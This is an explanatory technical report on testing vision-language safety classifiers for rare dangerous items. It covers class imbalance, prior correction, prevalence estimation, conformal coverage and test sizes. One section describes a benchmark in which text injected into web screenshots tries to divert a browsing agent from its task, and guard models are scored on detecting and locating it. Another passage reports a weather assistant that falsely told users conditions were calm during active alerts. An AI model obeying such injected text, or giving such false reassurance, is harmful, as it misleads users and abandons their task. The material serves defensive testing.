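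Ben Baruch and colleagues also set aside a few labelled images to choose the prompt. With five per rare class, recall was 58.6% on the rare birds and 83.5% on the common ones. However, the training set had only one image of each rare bird, so the five used to choose the prompt might have been more useful as training data. The study does not test this.

Averaging the scores from several unfamiliar prompts requires no extra labels. Combined with oversampling, it gave 68.2% on the rare birds and 84.4% on the common ones. The total is higher than with oversampling alone, but the scores for some common birds are lower.

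Switching prompts raised average rare-class recall by 0.3 to 9.1 points in all 24 combinations of the six models and four of the collections. Switching also helped after LoRA training, so the effect does not depend on retraining the whole language model.

The descriptions appear to be essential. When Ben Baruch and colleagues varied how the prompt listed the class names, without adding descriptions, rare-class recall changed by between −4.1 and +0.2 points. On birds, a model trained on bare names improved from 37.9% to 52.1% when the test prompt added descriptions, while training with descriptions and testing on bare names gave only 28.5%. On food and dogs, though, training with descriptions and testing on bare names worked better than the reverse, so an operator would have to try both.

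The suppression worsened as the imbalance grew. Recall on rare birds and aircraft had collapsed by the time common examples outnumbered rare ones by about 30 to 1, while recall on rare foods held up beyond 100 to 1. With the ratio fixed, recall also fell as the rare classes came to resemble the common ones more closely. Both conditions are likely in safety work, where dangerous items are scarce and many resemble something harmless. However, nobody has yet repeated the experiment with threats, and every image in it belonged to one of 20 named classes, whereas "benign" can cover almost anything.

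### Scaling down the fine-tuning

To find out whether training had erased the knowledge or only overridden it, Ben Baruch and colleagues separated the two parts of the computation. At each layer, they fed the same input h to the original layer and to its fine-tuned version. Call the original layer's change to the input P, and the extra change that fine-tuning introduced F. The next layer then receives

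h′ = h + P + λ × F

Setting λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model. Lowering λ weakens the effect of fine-tuning, and λ = 0 removes it from every layer but keeps the fine-tuned word embeddings and output stage.

With the training prompts, removing the part of the model that fine-tuning added raised rare-class recall from 67.9% to 89.2% on food and from 34.3% to 77.7% on aircraft. The model had evidently kept most of its knowledge of the rare classes. After the removal, a different prompt no longer did better than the training prompts, which suggests that switching prompts works by partly bypassing what fine-tuning added.

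The aircraft result looks suspiciously good, given that the untrained model's recall over all 20 aircraft classes was only 60.8%. Either the rare aircraft happened to be easier to recognise, or the original model tended to choose their names over those of similar-looking aircraft. This test measures recall only for the rare classes, so it cannot rule out the second explanation or show how much recall the common classes would lose.

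The researchers also measured the size of the fine-tuning part relative to the whole. A different prompt reduced this relative size in all 16 models they examined, but by only about 1 to 4%. It also fell for common classes. Such a small drop may not explain the whole gain. The content of the fine-tuning part probably matters more than its size, and measuring its size reveals little about its content.

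### Correcting for a skewed training set

A cheaper remedy is to leave the model alone and correct its probabilities. Suppose a developer trained it on 99 benign items for every malicious one, and it gives a new item a 10% probability of being malicious. The odds are 1 to 9. They already include the training odds of 1 to 99, so dividing by those leaves the evidence from the item itself:

(1/9) ÷ (1/99) = 99/9 = 11

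At equal prevalence, the odds would therefore be 11 to 1, a probability of 11/12, or 91.7%. The model's output reflected fairly strong evidence of danger, but the skewed training set had lowered the probability enough to obscure it.

But 91.7% is not the probability that this item is malicious, unless half of all items are. To get that, multiply the 11 by the odds expected in use:

| Prevalence in use | Calculation | Probability that the item is malicious |
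|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 × 1/1 | 91.7% |
| 5% | 11 × 1/19 | 36.7% |
| 1% | 11 × 1/99 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 11 × 1/999 | 1.1% |

If prevalence in use is the same as in training, the two steps cancel and the original 10% was right. The operator then needs a lower decision threshold rather than a new probability. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, which would flag this item in every row of the table.

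With more than two classes, the correction adds a constant to each class's score before the highest one wins. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) gives the form

corrected score = z + log(π̂/π)

where z is the logarithmic score, π the class's share of the training data and π̂ its share in use. For the birds, this would raise each rare class by log 29, or about 3.4, relative to a common one. Ben Baruch and colleagues already had the scores, so the correction would have cost them almost nothing to try. Their tables compare prompt changes with oversampling but not with this.

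The arithmetic is exact only if malicious and benign items each look the same in training as in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) warns that a few examples of a rare class often fail to represent it. If all five training photographs of handguns show the same pistol, the model may give a revolver a probability of 0.01%. Multiplying those odds by 99 raises the probability to only about 1%.

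A pretrained model also has its own bias, which the class counts in the fine-tuning set do not show. *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution* (2025) treats this as a separate bias to remove. The model's average prediction can replace the counts when correcting its outputs. Suppose the model gives "malicious" an average probability of 0.25% on a sample in which 1% of the items are malicious. Its implied prior odds are then 1 to 399 rather than the sample's 1 to 99, and an output of 10% becomes 97.8% when corrected to equal prevalence. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) uses average predictions for this correction and reports gains of 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points for image classifiers that had already been rebalanced.

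The prevalence in use may also be unknown, but Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate it from unlabelled items. Their procedure starts with a guess, uses it to correct every item's probability, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the next guess, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. The method needs well-calibrated probabilities, which zero-shot models often lack. Iqbal and colleagues applied it to Jev with the model's average prediction as the starting prior. On hate speech, where Jev's calibration error was about 28 points before any change in prevalence, the correction lowered the error under changed prevalence by only 1.8 points, much less than recalibration on labelled examples did.

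Estimating prevalence from labelled items in the actual stream is safer. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) adds one constant to the log-odds of every item, chosen so that the average probability matches the prevalence in a labelled pilot sample. The pilot sample has to be large, because if 1,000 items contain ten malicious ones, the true prevalence could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%.

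With two classes, none of these corrections changes the order of the items, so a dangerous item that the model ranked low stays low.

### What rebalancing can and cannot add

Loss weighting reaches much the same place as oversampling by another route. Instead of repeating a rare example, the developer multiplies its penalty:

L = −Σ w(y) × log p(y | x)

Giving each malicious example a weight w of 99 has the same total effect as including 99 copies of it. Neither method adds new images. Both teach the model to answer as if the classes were equally common, so it would directly assign 91.7% to the item from the previous example. An operator who treats that figure as the probability in deployment will raise far too many alarms.

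van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured this with logistic regression, a much simpler method than a VLM. They predicted which ovarian tumours were malignant from the patient's age and two features of the tumour. About 19% of the training cases were malignant. Without rebalancing, the model found about 30% of the cancers at a threshold of 50%. Rebalancing raised this to around 70%, but so did simply lowering the threshold to 19%, and the AUROC stayed at 0.79 to 0.80 throughout.

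Rebalancing also inflated the probabilities by about the amount the prior correction predicts. With 4.2 benign cases per malignant one, the log-odds should rise by log 4.2, or 1.44. The measured excess was between 1.32 and 1.50. Elkan likewise argued in 2001 that rebalancing has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree learners.

The bird experiment doesn't fit this neatly. If oversampling had only moved a threshold, the common birds should have lost much more than a point when the rare ones gained 17. Unlike logistic regression, a large network can change its internal features during training, so repeating rare examples may preserve distinctions that training on the common classes would otherwise overwrite. Both are therefore worth testing on a VLM, with the threshold set afterwards on items in their natural proportions.

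Using resampling and a prior correction together, both at full strength, can correct for the same class imbalance twice. In *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023), an image classifier trained on 100 times as many examples of its most common class as of its rarest. Accuracy on the scarcest classes was 18.2% with resampling, 26.1% with a prior correction during training and 31.4% with both. But accuracy on the most common classes fell from over 62% with either method alone to 48.7% with both, and overall accuracy also fell below that of either method alone.

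Synthetic examples can add variety, within limits. SMOTE, a common method for numerical data, picks a rare example x and a similar one x′ and creates a point between them:

x_new = x + u × (x′ − x)

where u is a random number from 0 to 1. It fills the space between known cases and cannot produce a kind of case that nobody has collected. In the ovarian cancer study it did no better than plain repetition.

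For images, simulation can add more if the physics is accurate. Much of OneFocus's gain came from composite baggage scans, which STING-BEE also uses. Such scans add new arrangements of known weapons, but not weapons missing from the source material. If only the dangerous class contains synthetic images, the model may learn to recognise traces of the software instead of the danger. Producing harmless images with the same software prevents this.

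Hard negatives (harmless examples that resemble dangerous ones) help a model learn where the boundary between the two classes lies. They mainly reduce false alarms, as they probably did for the models trained on scam videos. The fraud-tuned text model, which had poor precision, may have been trained on too few. Because hard negatives are harmless, they cannot show the model a new form of danger.

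They also bring a risk seen in the bird experiment, where a common look-alike suppressed the rare class. A developer who adds 1,000 toy guns to a set with five real ones may teach the model that anything shaped like a gun is harmless. Adding real guns in similar poses and settings would help most. If there are none to add, the developer can oversample the five and check recall on real guns after every new batch of toys.

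Hard negatives also complicate the prior correction. They make the benign half of the training set look more dangerous than ordinary traffic, so training and use differ in more than the ratio of class counts. Multiplying by 99 is then the wrong correction, and the developer has to recalibrate on a sample of ordinary traffic.

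## Measuring evidence and rare cases in a test

Accuracy alone won't show a developer whether rebalancing the training data or moving a threshold worked. A test has to score the evidence as well as the label to reveal unsupported verdicts, and it needs enough rare cases to measure how often the model misses them.

### Scoring the verdict and its evidence together

Lee and Choi (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, did the first of these for web pages. A software agent browsing on a user's behalf may encounter text meant to divert it from its task. A VLM acting as a guard receives the user's instruction and a screenshot, and judges whether any text in the screenshot conflicts with the instruction. If so, it must quote the text and draw a box around it. The right verdict depends on the instruction. For example, a banner inviting visitors to join a mailing list conflicts with "compare the room prices"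 but not with "sign me up for the mailing list".

The Mind2Web-Injection benchmark has 9,954 instruction-screenshot pairs, based on 2,092 screenshots of real websites. Lee and Choi inserted text into the screenshots, so they know exactly where it is. The text conflicts with the instruction in 62% of the pairs, agrees with it in 24% and is unrelated to it in 14%.

Average precision, which covers all thresholds, would be 0.62 if a model scored the pairs at random. The joint score counts only the attacks that a model both detects and locates:

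joint score = recall × share of detected attacks located correctly

A location is correct if the model's box and the true one overlap by at least 30% of their combined area. The table gives the results from September 2026. (The published recall leaves out a few attacks, so the product can differ slightly from the joint score.)

| Model | Average precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Right text quoted | Right place marked | Joint score |
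|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0.886 | 73.4% | 11.0% | 90.0% | 88.6% | 0.640 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.769 | 48.2% | 12.6% | 98.5% | 94.0% | 0.453 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.752 | 54.1% | 17.9% | 98.1% | 78.8% | 0.426 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.751 | 40.3% | 11.8% | 91.3% | 11.7% | 0.047 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.726 | 63.4% | 47.7% | 42.5% | 2.8% | 0.018 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.709 | 42.1% | 17.6% | 82.2% | 47.6% | 0.201 |

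Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama 4 Scout have almost the same average precision, but their joint scores differ ninefold. Much of that gap comes from how well the models draw boxes. Llama 4 Scout quoted the right text for 91% of the attacks it detected. If a correct quotation counted as evidence instead of a correct box, the two joint scores would be about 0.53 and 0.37. Gemma 3 27B is more worrying because it quoted the right text for fewer than half of the attacks it detected.

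Coordinate errors can easily look like missing evidence in a test. The models use different coordinate systems, and before Lee and Choi converted them, almost every model seemed unable to locate anything. They also had each model transcribe the text inside its own box. If the transcription didn't match the model's earlier quotation, the model searched again by choosing among numbered strips of the page. Under a stricter requirement of 50% overlap, this raised Llama 4 Scout's share of correct locations from 3.8% to 32.7%. An earlier version of this check asked the models whether the box contained the quoted text, and they answered yes for many wrong boxes.

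This kind of score can't cover "benign" verdicts, because they usually have no image region to point to. *Benchmarking Answer-Grounding Consistency in Remote Sensing Visual Question Answering* (2026) leaves 5,328 questions out of its evidence scores because the object in question was absent from the image. A tester has to check such verdicts another way, for instance by changing the input.

### Changing one side of the comparison

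A correct box doesn't show that the verdict depended on the text inside it. Lee and Choi therefore took the attacks that each model had detected and wrote a new instruction that endorsed the text the model had quoted, which made "no conflict" the right verdict. GPT-5.6-luna revised its verdict in 99.9% of cases. Qwen3-VL-32B did so in only 58.7%, although it was the best at locating the text. In the other 41%, it may have been reacting to the tone of the text without comparing it properly with the instruction. The models received only words in this check, so a good result doesn't show that a model would read the page correctly.

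For the second check, Lee and Choi kept the instruction and made 6,168 edited copies of the conflicting screenshots, with new text in the same place and style that agreed with the instruction. GPT-5.6-luna no longer raised an alarm on 79.8% of the copies, Qwen3-VL-32B on 69.5% and Gemma 3 27B on 22.9%.

These figures need to be reported with the ordinary false-positive rate, because a model that flagged 10% of all pages at random would appear to withdraw 90% of its alarms.

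A tester can also withhold the evidence at first. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), models received visual material in stages and gave 39% of their correct answers before seeing the evidence for them.

In Mind2Web-Injection, 62% of pages contain an attack, far more than an agent would meet in ordinary browsing. At that share, about 92% of GPT-5.6-luna's alarms are correct. If 1% of pages contained an attack, with the same recall and false-positive rate, 6% of its alarms would be correct. That estimate is probably too low, because every harmless page in the benchmark also contains added text, and 81% of the model's false alarms concerned that text. If only the other 19% of false alarms occurred on ordinary pages, the false-positive rate would be about 2.1%, and about 26% of alarms would be correct.

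### Estimating how common the danger is

To convert results this way, an operator needs to know the prevalence in use. When dangers are rare, counting the model's flags on a random sample is a poor way to estimate it, because most of the flags are false alarms.

Suppose that 0.1% of items are dangerous, and that the model has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Out of 100,000 items, it flags 80 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 500 of the 99,900 harmless ones. It flags 0.58% in total, nearly six times the true prevalence. With recall r, false-positive rate f and true prevalence θ, the calculation is

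measured = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (measured − f) / (r − f)

and here (0.58% − 0.5%) / (80% − 0.5%) is 0.1%, as it should be. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, for language models that label data.

The correction requires an accurate estimate of f. If the operator estimates f at 0.4%, the formula gives a prevalence of 0.23%, more than twice the true value. With an estimate of 0.6%, it gives a negative number. Five false alarms among 1,000 harmless items would be compatible with any rate from 0.2% to 1.2%, a range too wide for the correction to be useful. Estimating f to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 76,000 harmless items, and the estimated prevalence could still range from 0.04% to 0.16%. Errors in recall matter much less. If recall were 60% instead of 80%,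 the measured figure would fall only from 0.58% to 0.56%.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searched police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, avoids the problem by applying the correction only within a preselected group of reports. Apparent prevalence in that group was about a thousand times higher than in the whole collection. Cases outside the group need a separate check. The correction also becomes unstable when r and f are close, because the formula then divides by a number near zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). If a model never flags anything, no formula can recover the true rate from its output (*Catching One in Five*, 2026).

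For over a year, Pinterest has used a system based on these ideas to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks a given rule. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. Each day, it draws a sample that favours items with more views or higher risk scores, and a VLM labels them. The estimate then weights each item to correct for its chance of selection. If two items have equal views but one was ten times as likely to be sampled, that item counts a tenth as much as the other. In three policy areas, using risk scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 without biasing the estimate.

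By default, the system reports prevalence without the correction for label errors. Dobi and colleagues switch the correction on when the estimated false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between the model's labels and human ones grows too large. In the example above, f is 86% of the measured prevalence, so the correction would apply. Pinterest keeps the absolute prevalence confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often the correction is needed.

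People check a random part of the daily sample, which gives r and f for the content that users see. A separate test set could be badly misleading. On one expert-labelled set, Gemini 3.1 Pro's false-positive rate was six percentage points higher than GPT-5.4's (both are spring 2026 models, since replaced). If that difference carried over to a stream with a prevalence of 0.1%, switching between the models would change the measured prevalence by about six percentage points. The difference would probably be smaller in the stream, because test sets tend to contain more borderline items.

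### Good coverage on average, none for one class

A model with low confidence in any single label can return several. For a chest X-ray, it might return "pneumonia or normal" and leave the choice to a doctor. This list is called a prediction set, and coverage is the share of items whose set contains the right label.

Conformal prediction gives each item a set of labels, with the aim that a chosen share of the sets, such as 90%, contain the right label. This share is called the coverage. The tester first scores how badly the right label fits each labelled example, for instance as one minus the probability the model gave that label. With 99 examples, the 90th smallest score becomes the threshold for 90% coverage. If it is 0.85, the set for a new item includes every label with a probability of at least 15%. An X-ray with probabilities of 60% for pneumonia, 25% for normal and 10% for a tumour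 would get the first two labels. If new items come from the same source as the examples, the sets contain the right label at least 90% of the time on average.

That average weights each class by its prevalence. Suppose 99% of items are benign and 1% are malicious, and the sets cover 91% of the benign items but never include "malicious" for the malicious ones. Overall coverage is 0.99 × 91%, or 90.1%, so the system meets its target while missing every malicious item. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) proposes weighting classes equally, which would give 45.5% here and expose the failure.

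Sharma and Dutta (August 2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, measured how far coverage for individual classes can fall below the average. They used CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, which match images with captions and don't generate answers. They set the thresholds on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, aiming for 90% coverage, and then tested the models on sketches of the same objects. Average coverage was still about 86%, but 10 to 12% of the classes were below 70%, and the worst class had zero coverage. With about 50 sketches per class, a class with true coverage of 90% would almost never fall below 70% by chance.

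The classes in this test were about equally common, so rarity didn't cause the failure. The sets failed on the objects that the models recognised badly in sketches. For CLIP, coverage of a class correlated strongly with accuracy on its sketches (0.70) but hardly at all with accuracy on its photographs (0.14). An operator therefore couldn't have identified the failing classes from the original test. In safety work the failing class may also be rare, in which case its failures barely change the average.

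Raising the target to 99.9% doesn't solve this. CLIP's sets then contained 453 of the 1,000 labels on average and still covered only 31% of the worst class. Setting a separate threshold for each class on photographs left the worst class at zero. Setting thresholds on labelled sketches helped, but 15 sketches per class raised coverage of the worst class only to between 50 and 55%. With n examples, the threshold is the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest. With five examples, that is position six, which doesn't exist, so the set has to include every label. A class needs at least nine examples before its threshold can exclude anything.

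### How many dangerous items a test needs

A model that misses none of 30 dangerous items can still have a miss rate of nearly 10%. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent items is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 30, this chance is 5% when p = 9.5%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends 3/n as a shortcut for estimating p this way to surgeons whose patients have had no complications so far. The table also shows how uncertain a measured recall of 90% is.

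| Dangerous items | Highest likely miss rate after zero misses | Likely recall if the model finds 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 74–97% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 83–94% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 86–93% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 88–92% |

Near-duplicates make a test smaller than it looks. Ten frames of the same fall tell the tester little more than one frame.

Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, gives a cautionary example with a text model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no access to official weather alerts and was instructed to say so. In a pilot with 16 cases, the model never told users that conditions were calm during an active alert. In the full October 2026 study, it made this error in 31 of 69 cases (45%). Fadurudeen attributes the difference to the size of the pilot, but zero out of 16 is compatible only with rates up to about 19%, so chance is unlikely to explain the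 whole gap. The scoring may have mattered more, because across all versions of the assistant, an automatic text-matching rule found only 4 of the 57 false reassurances that Fadurudeen identified by hand.

### A worked test

Suppose an online marketplace receives 20,000 product photos a day and expects about 20 of them to show a prohibited weapon. Its staff can review 150 photos a day. The results below are invented.

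| Part of the test | Photos | Flagged | "Cannot judge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, 30 of each of ten types | 300 | 270 | 18 |
| Ordinary harmless photos from the site | 5,000 | 20 | 25 |
| Harmless lookalikes, such as toys and film props | 300 | 45 | 15 |
| Blank or unrelated images | 200 | 12 | 150 |

The photos of weapons have to come from a separate collection, because a random sample would need about 300,000 photos to include 300 of them. If the marketplace found them with the same model, the collection would lack the weapons that the model misses, and recall would look too high. The false-positive rate has to be measured on ordinary photos. Huang and colleagues studied a detector of economic announcements whose perfect precision on dates with real announcements hid a false-positive rate of about 36%.

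**Alarms per day.** The model flags 90% of the weapons, or about 18 a day, and 0.4% of the ordinary photos, or about 80 a day. Precision is therefore about 18%. The likely range for false alarms is 52 to 123 a day, so the staff could handle the flagged photos even at the upper end. A low false-positive rate can still produce an unworkable number of alarms. In *Evidence of Absence* (2026), a warning system for drivers had a target false-positive rate of 1% per time window, which came to 58 false alarms an hour. That figure is rough because it rests on about six minutes of hazard-free recordings.

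**Results by type.** The model called 12 of the 300 weapons harmless. If all 12 were folding knives, it missed at least 40% of the 30 photos of that type, although its recall over all types was 90%. With 30 photos per type, the test can detect a failure of that size but not a miss rate of 5%.

The model flags 15% of the lookalikes, compared with 0.4% of ordinary photos. Matched pairs would show more than these rates do. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* used 355 pairs of building-site images that differ in how close a worker stands to an excavator. InternVL3.5-8B called every safe image hazardous, but it gave the dangerous image the higher hazard score in 73% of pairs. The false alarms alone would suggest that the model couldn't tell the scenes apart at all.

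**Blank inputs.** A model should answer "cannot judge" for a blank image, and either "cannot judge" or "no weapon" for an unrelated photo. Here the model flagged 12 of these images, so some of its alarms on real photos may also lack support. The same control can show whether an improvement depends on the image, which a mirage score alone can't. *GeoPID* (2026) reports that changing a model's internal signals raised accuracy by 13.9 points on questions that need both text and image. The gain was only 0.3 points with a blank image, and accuracy fell by 3.3 points with the wrong image.

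For each flagged weapon, the model must name the object and give its location, and a person checks the answer. If it gets both right for 216 of the 270 flagged weapons, the joint score is 216/300, or 72%. The tester then replaces the weapon with a harmless object in some of these photos and counts how often the model stops flagging them.

The model answered "cannot judge" for 18 weapon photos. If staff review those photos, the miss rate is 4%. If the system lets them through, it is 10%. But the model also abstains on 0.5% of ordinary photos, which adds about 100 photos a day for review and brings the daily total to nearly 200, more than the staff can handle. The marketplace would have to hire reviewers, reduce the false alarms or accept more misses.

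The tester should also count abstentions separately for each type of weapon and each kind of photo. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) tested image–text matching models on bird photos and let them abstain on the 20% they were least certain about. It measured certainty either by the highest class score or by the gap between the two highest scores. The share of photos answered differed 2.5 to 5.5 times as much between groups with the gap as with the highest score, and the photo's background affected the gap. Using the highest score made abstention more even but increased the overall error, so the marketplace would have to compare both rules on its own photos.
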